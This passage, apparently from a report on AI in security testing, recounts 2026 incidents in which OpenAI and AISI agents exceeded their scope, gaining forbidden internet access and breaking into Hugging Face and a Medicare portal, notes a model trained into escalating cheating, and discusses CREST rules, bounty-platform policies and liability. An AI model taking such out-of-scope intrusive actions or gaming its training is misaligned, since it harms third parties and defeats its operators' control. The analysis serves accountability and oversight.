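Hugging Face caught the break-in itself and published a disclosure on July 16, but it needed OpenAI to tell it who was responsible. It had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and had struggled with commercial AI models that refused much of the analysis. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related incident in early July didn't grasp what that meant.

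AISI noticed the activity more quickly, on July 28, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report a week later, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted.

In Australia, OpenAI took about four weeks to report an intrusion it had already recorded. It then emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, collects security tips from the public. That inbox is suitable for a stranger who has found a flaw, but it was a poor choice for a company whose own agent had broken in. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after OpenAI sent it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a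 detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

The delay left the government badly informed. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the OpenAI test that had reached Hugging Face. Apparently, neither the agency nor OpenAI knew then that another OpenAI agent had been inside a government system five weeks earlier. Belgian law, by comparison, gives researchers who want its protection 24 hours to make a first report.

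### The testing industry's rules on AI

Professional testing firms use AI widely but rarely let it act alone. CREST, an industry body that accredits such firms, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the methods of particular real attackers and are common in banking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 21 of them (81%) use AI beyond experimentation, most often for writing reports, followed by gathering information about the target and preparing the attack.

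None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy lets AI carry out testing by itself, although one commercial provider does. Sixty-eight percent of respondents ranked scope and operational control among their top three risks. The answers come from a small group of firms that mostly serve careful clients, so they may be a poor guide to how an independent tester uses an agent at home.

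The firms were more cautious about data than about autonomy. Ninety-two percent thought they needed a client's explicit approval to send its information to an outside AI service, but only 62% thought they needed it for autonomous testing actions. Some may have assumed that a contract for an attack already covers whatever tool carries it out. The client and its hosting company might disagree if the test took the client's site down.

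CREST's report says firms need records of what the AI did, when staff intervened and which decisions affected the test. Requiring a person to approve each step makes an out-of-scope action less likely, but it also slows the attack. The result may then be misleading if the client wants to know how quickly its defenders would notice a real intruder. CREST recommends documenting such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions.

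In July 2026, CREST added an AI module to its penetration testing accreditation. An independent assessor checks how the firm governs its use of AI. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) quotes CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that, "unlike voluntary agreements", the accreditation connects to CREST's complaints and discipline processes. Ten firms had the accreditation by September 3, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026).

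The module gives a client somewhere to complain if an accredited firm's agent goes out of scope, but it is optional for CREST members. It also certifies the firm's general practices, so a client still has to ask how the firm will supervise an agent on this job.

A bounty hunter has no firm or accreditor, only the rules of the platform and the bounty program. HackerOne's penalties for misusing AI tools target people who submit many poor or unverified reports. They don't specify how closely a researcher must watch an agent before there is a report. The ordinary conduct rules partly cover this, since they apply to whoever holds the account. Bugcrowd's points for testing outside the scope count against the researcher, whether a person or software sent the requests.

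Those rules are harder to follow with an agent. Software can easily exceed Intigriti's limit of 10 requests a second, which is easy to keep when testing by hand. Intigriti also tells researchers to stop and report after getting in, so the researcher has to configure the agent to stop at that point. Intigriti's username header identifies the person responsible, so a company that sees strange traffic knows whom to contact, but it can't tell from the header whether a person or an agent sent the requests. Some programs restrict automated tools further, so a researcher has to read each policy before starting an agent.

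### Who answers for an out-of-scope action?

Suppose the agent testing Harbour Shop follows the link to the payment site and breaks in. The payment company may want to hold someone responsible, and there are at least four candidates. Existing rules and contracts treat them differently.

| Party | What the rules and contracts say |
|---|---|
| Tester | Bounty platforms can warn or ban the account holder. The rules of engagement for a penetration test name the testers and limit what they may do. |
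| Testing firm | NIST makes external testers responsible for having proper authority. CREST can discipline an accredited firm. OpenAI's terms require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. |
| Tool maker | Terms such as Rapid7's have the customer warrant that it may test the target. |
| Model provider | OpenAI's cyber abuse policy forbids work beyond the permission granted. Providers can cut off a customer that breaks their rules. |

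The contracts tend to hold whoever started the test responsible. That is mostly sensible, because the testing firm has read the contract with Harbour Shop, chooses how much freedom to give the agent and can turn it off. The model provider may not know that Harbour Shop is the target. Under the principal-agent view that Happe and colleagues describe, the firm remains responsible for the foreseeable results of what it delegates. Since the summer of 2026, it has been much easier to foresee that an agent might go out of scope. AISI could write that it hadn't anticipated how far its agents would go, but a firm that runs an unsupervised agent now would find that harder to say.

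The provider should arguably bear some of the responsibility, because the customer can't inspect how the model was trained. OpenAI found that training had rewarded one of its models for increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. A testing firm could not have discovered this beforehand. The firm's instructions might also be clear and still fail, as AISI's did when it told the model that the target was a real person.

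How the customer runs the model should also affect how much responsibility it bears for containing the agent. OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the systems around an exercise, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's ordinary setup and instructions. A firm that uses a provider's normal product can reasonably expect those protections to work, but one that asks for them to be removed, as AISI did for good reasons, takes on more of the responsibility.

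Responsibility is easier to assign when the provider runs the agent itself. In the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, OpenAI was the tester or operator, the tool maker and the model provider, and it had no customer to pass the costs to. Australia's inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", which may help it under laws that depend on intent, but the law on a provider's liability is unsettled.

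Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His goodwill may make a lawsuit less likely, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Uber case, it can't retroactively make the break-in an authorized test.

In the Harbour Shop example, the payment company could sue the tester, the firm or the provider, and the contracts would mainly determine which of them reimbursed the others.

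Harbour Shop and the firm could settle some of this in the rules of engagement. They could name the person who watches the agent and can stop it at any hour, require the agent to halt whenever it reaches a system that isn't on the target list, and agree who phones the other company, and how soon, if it doesn't halt. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has described having such an agreement with the people its agents reached. Making one in advance would have been hard, because neither knew who those people would be.
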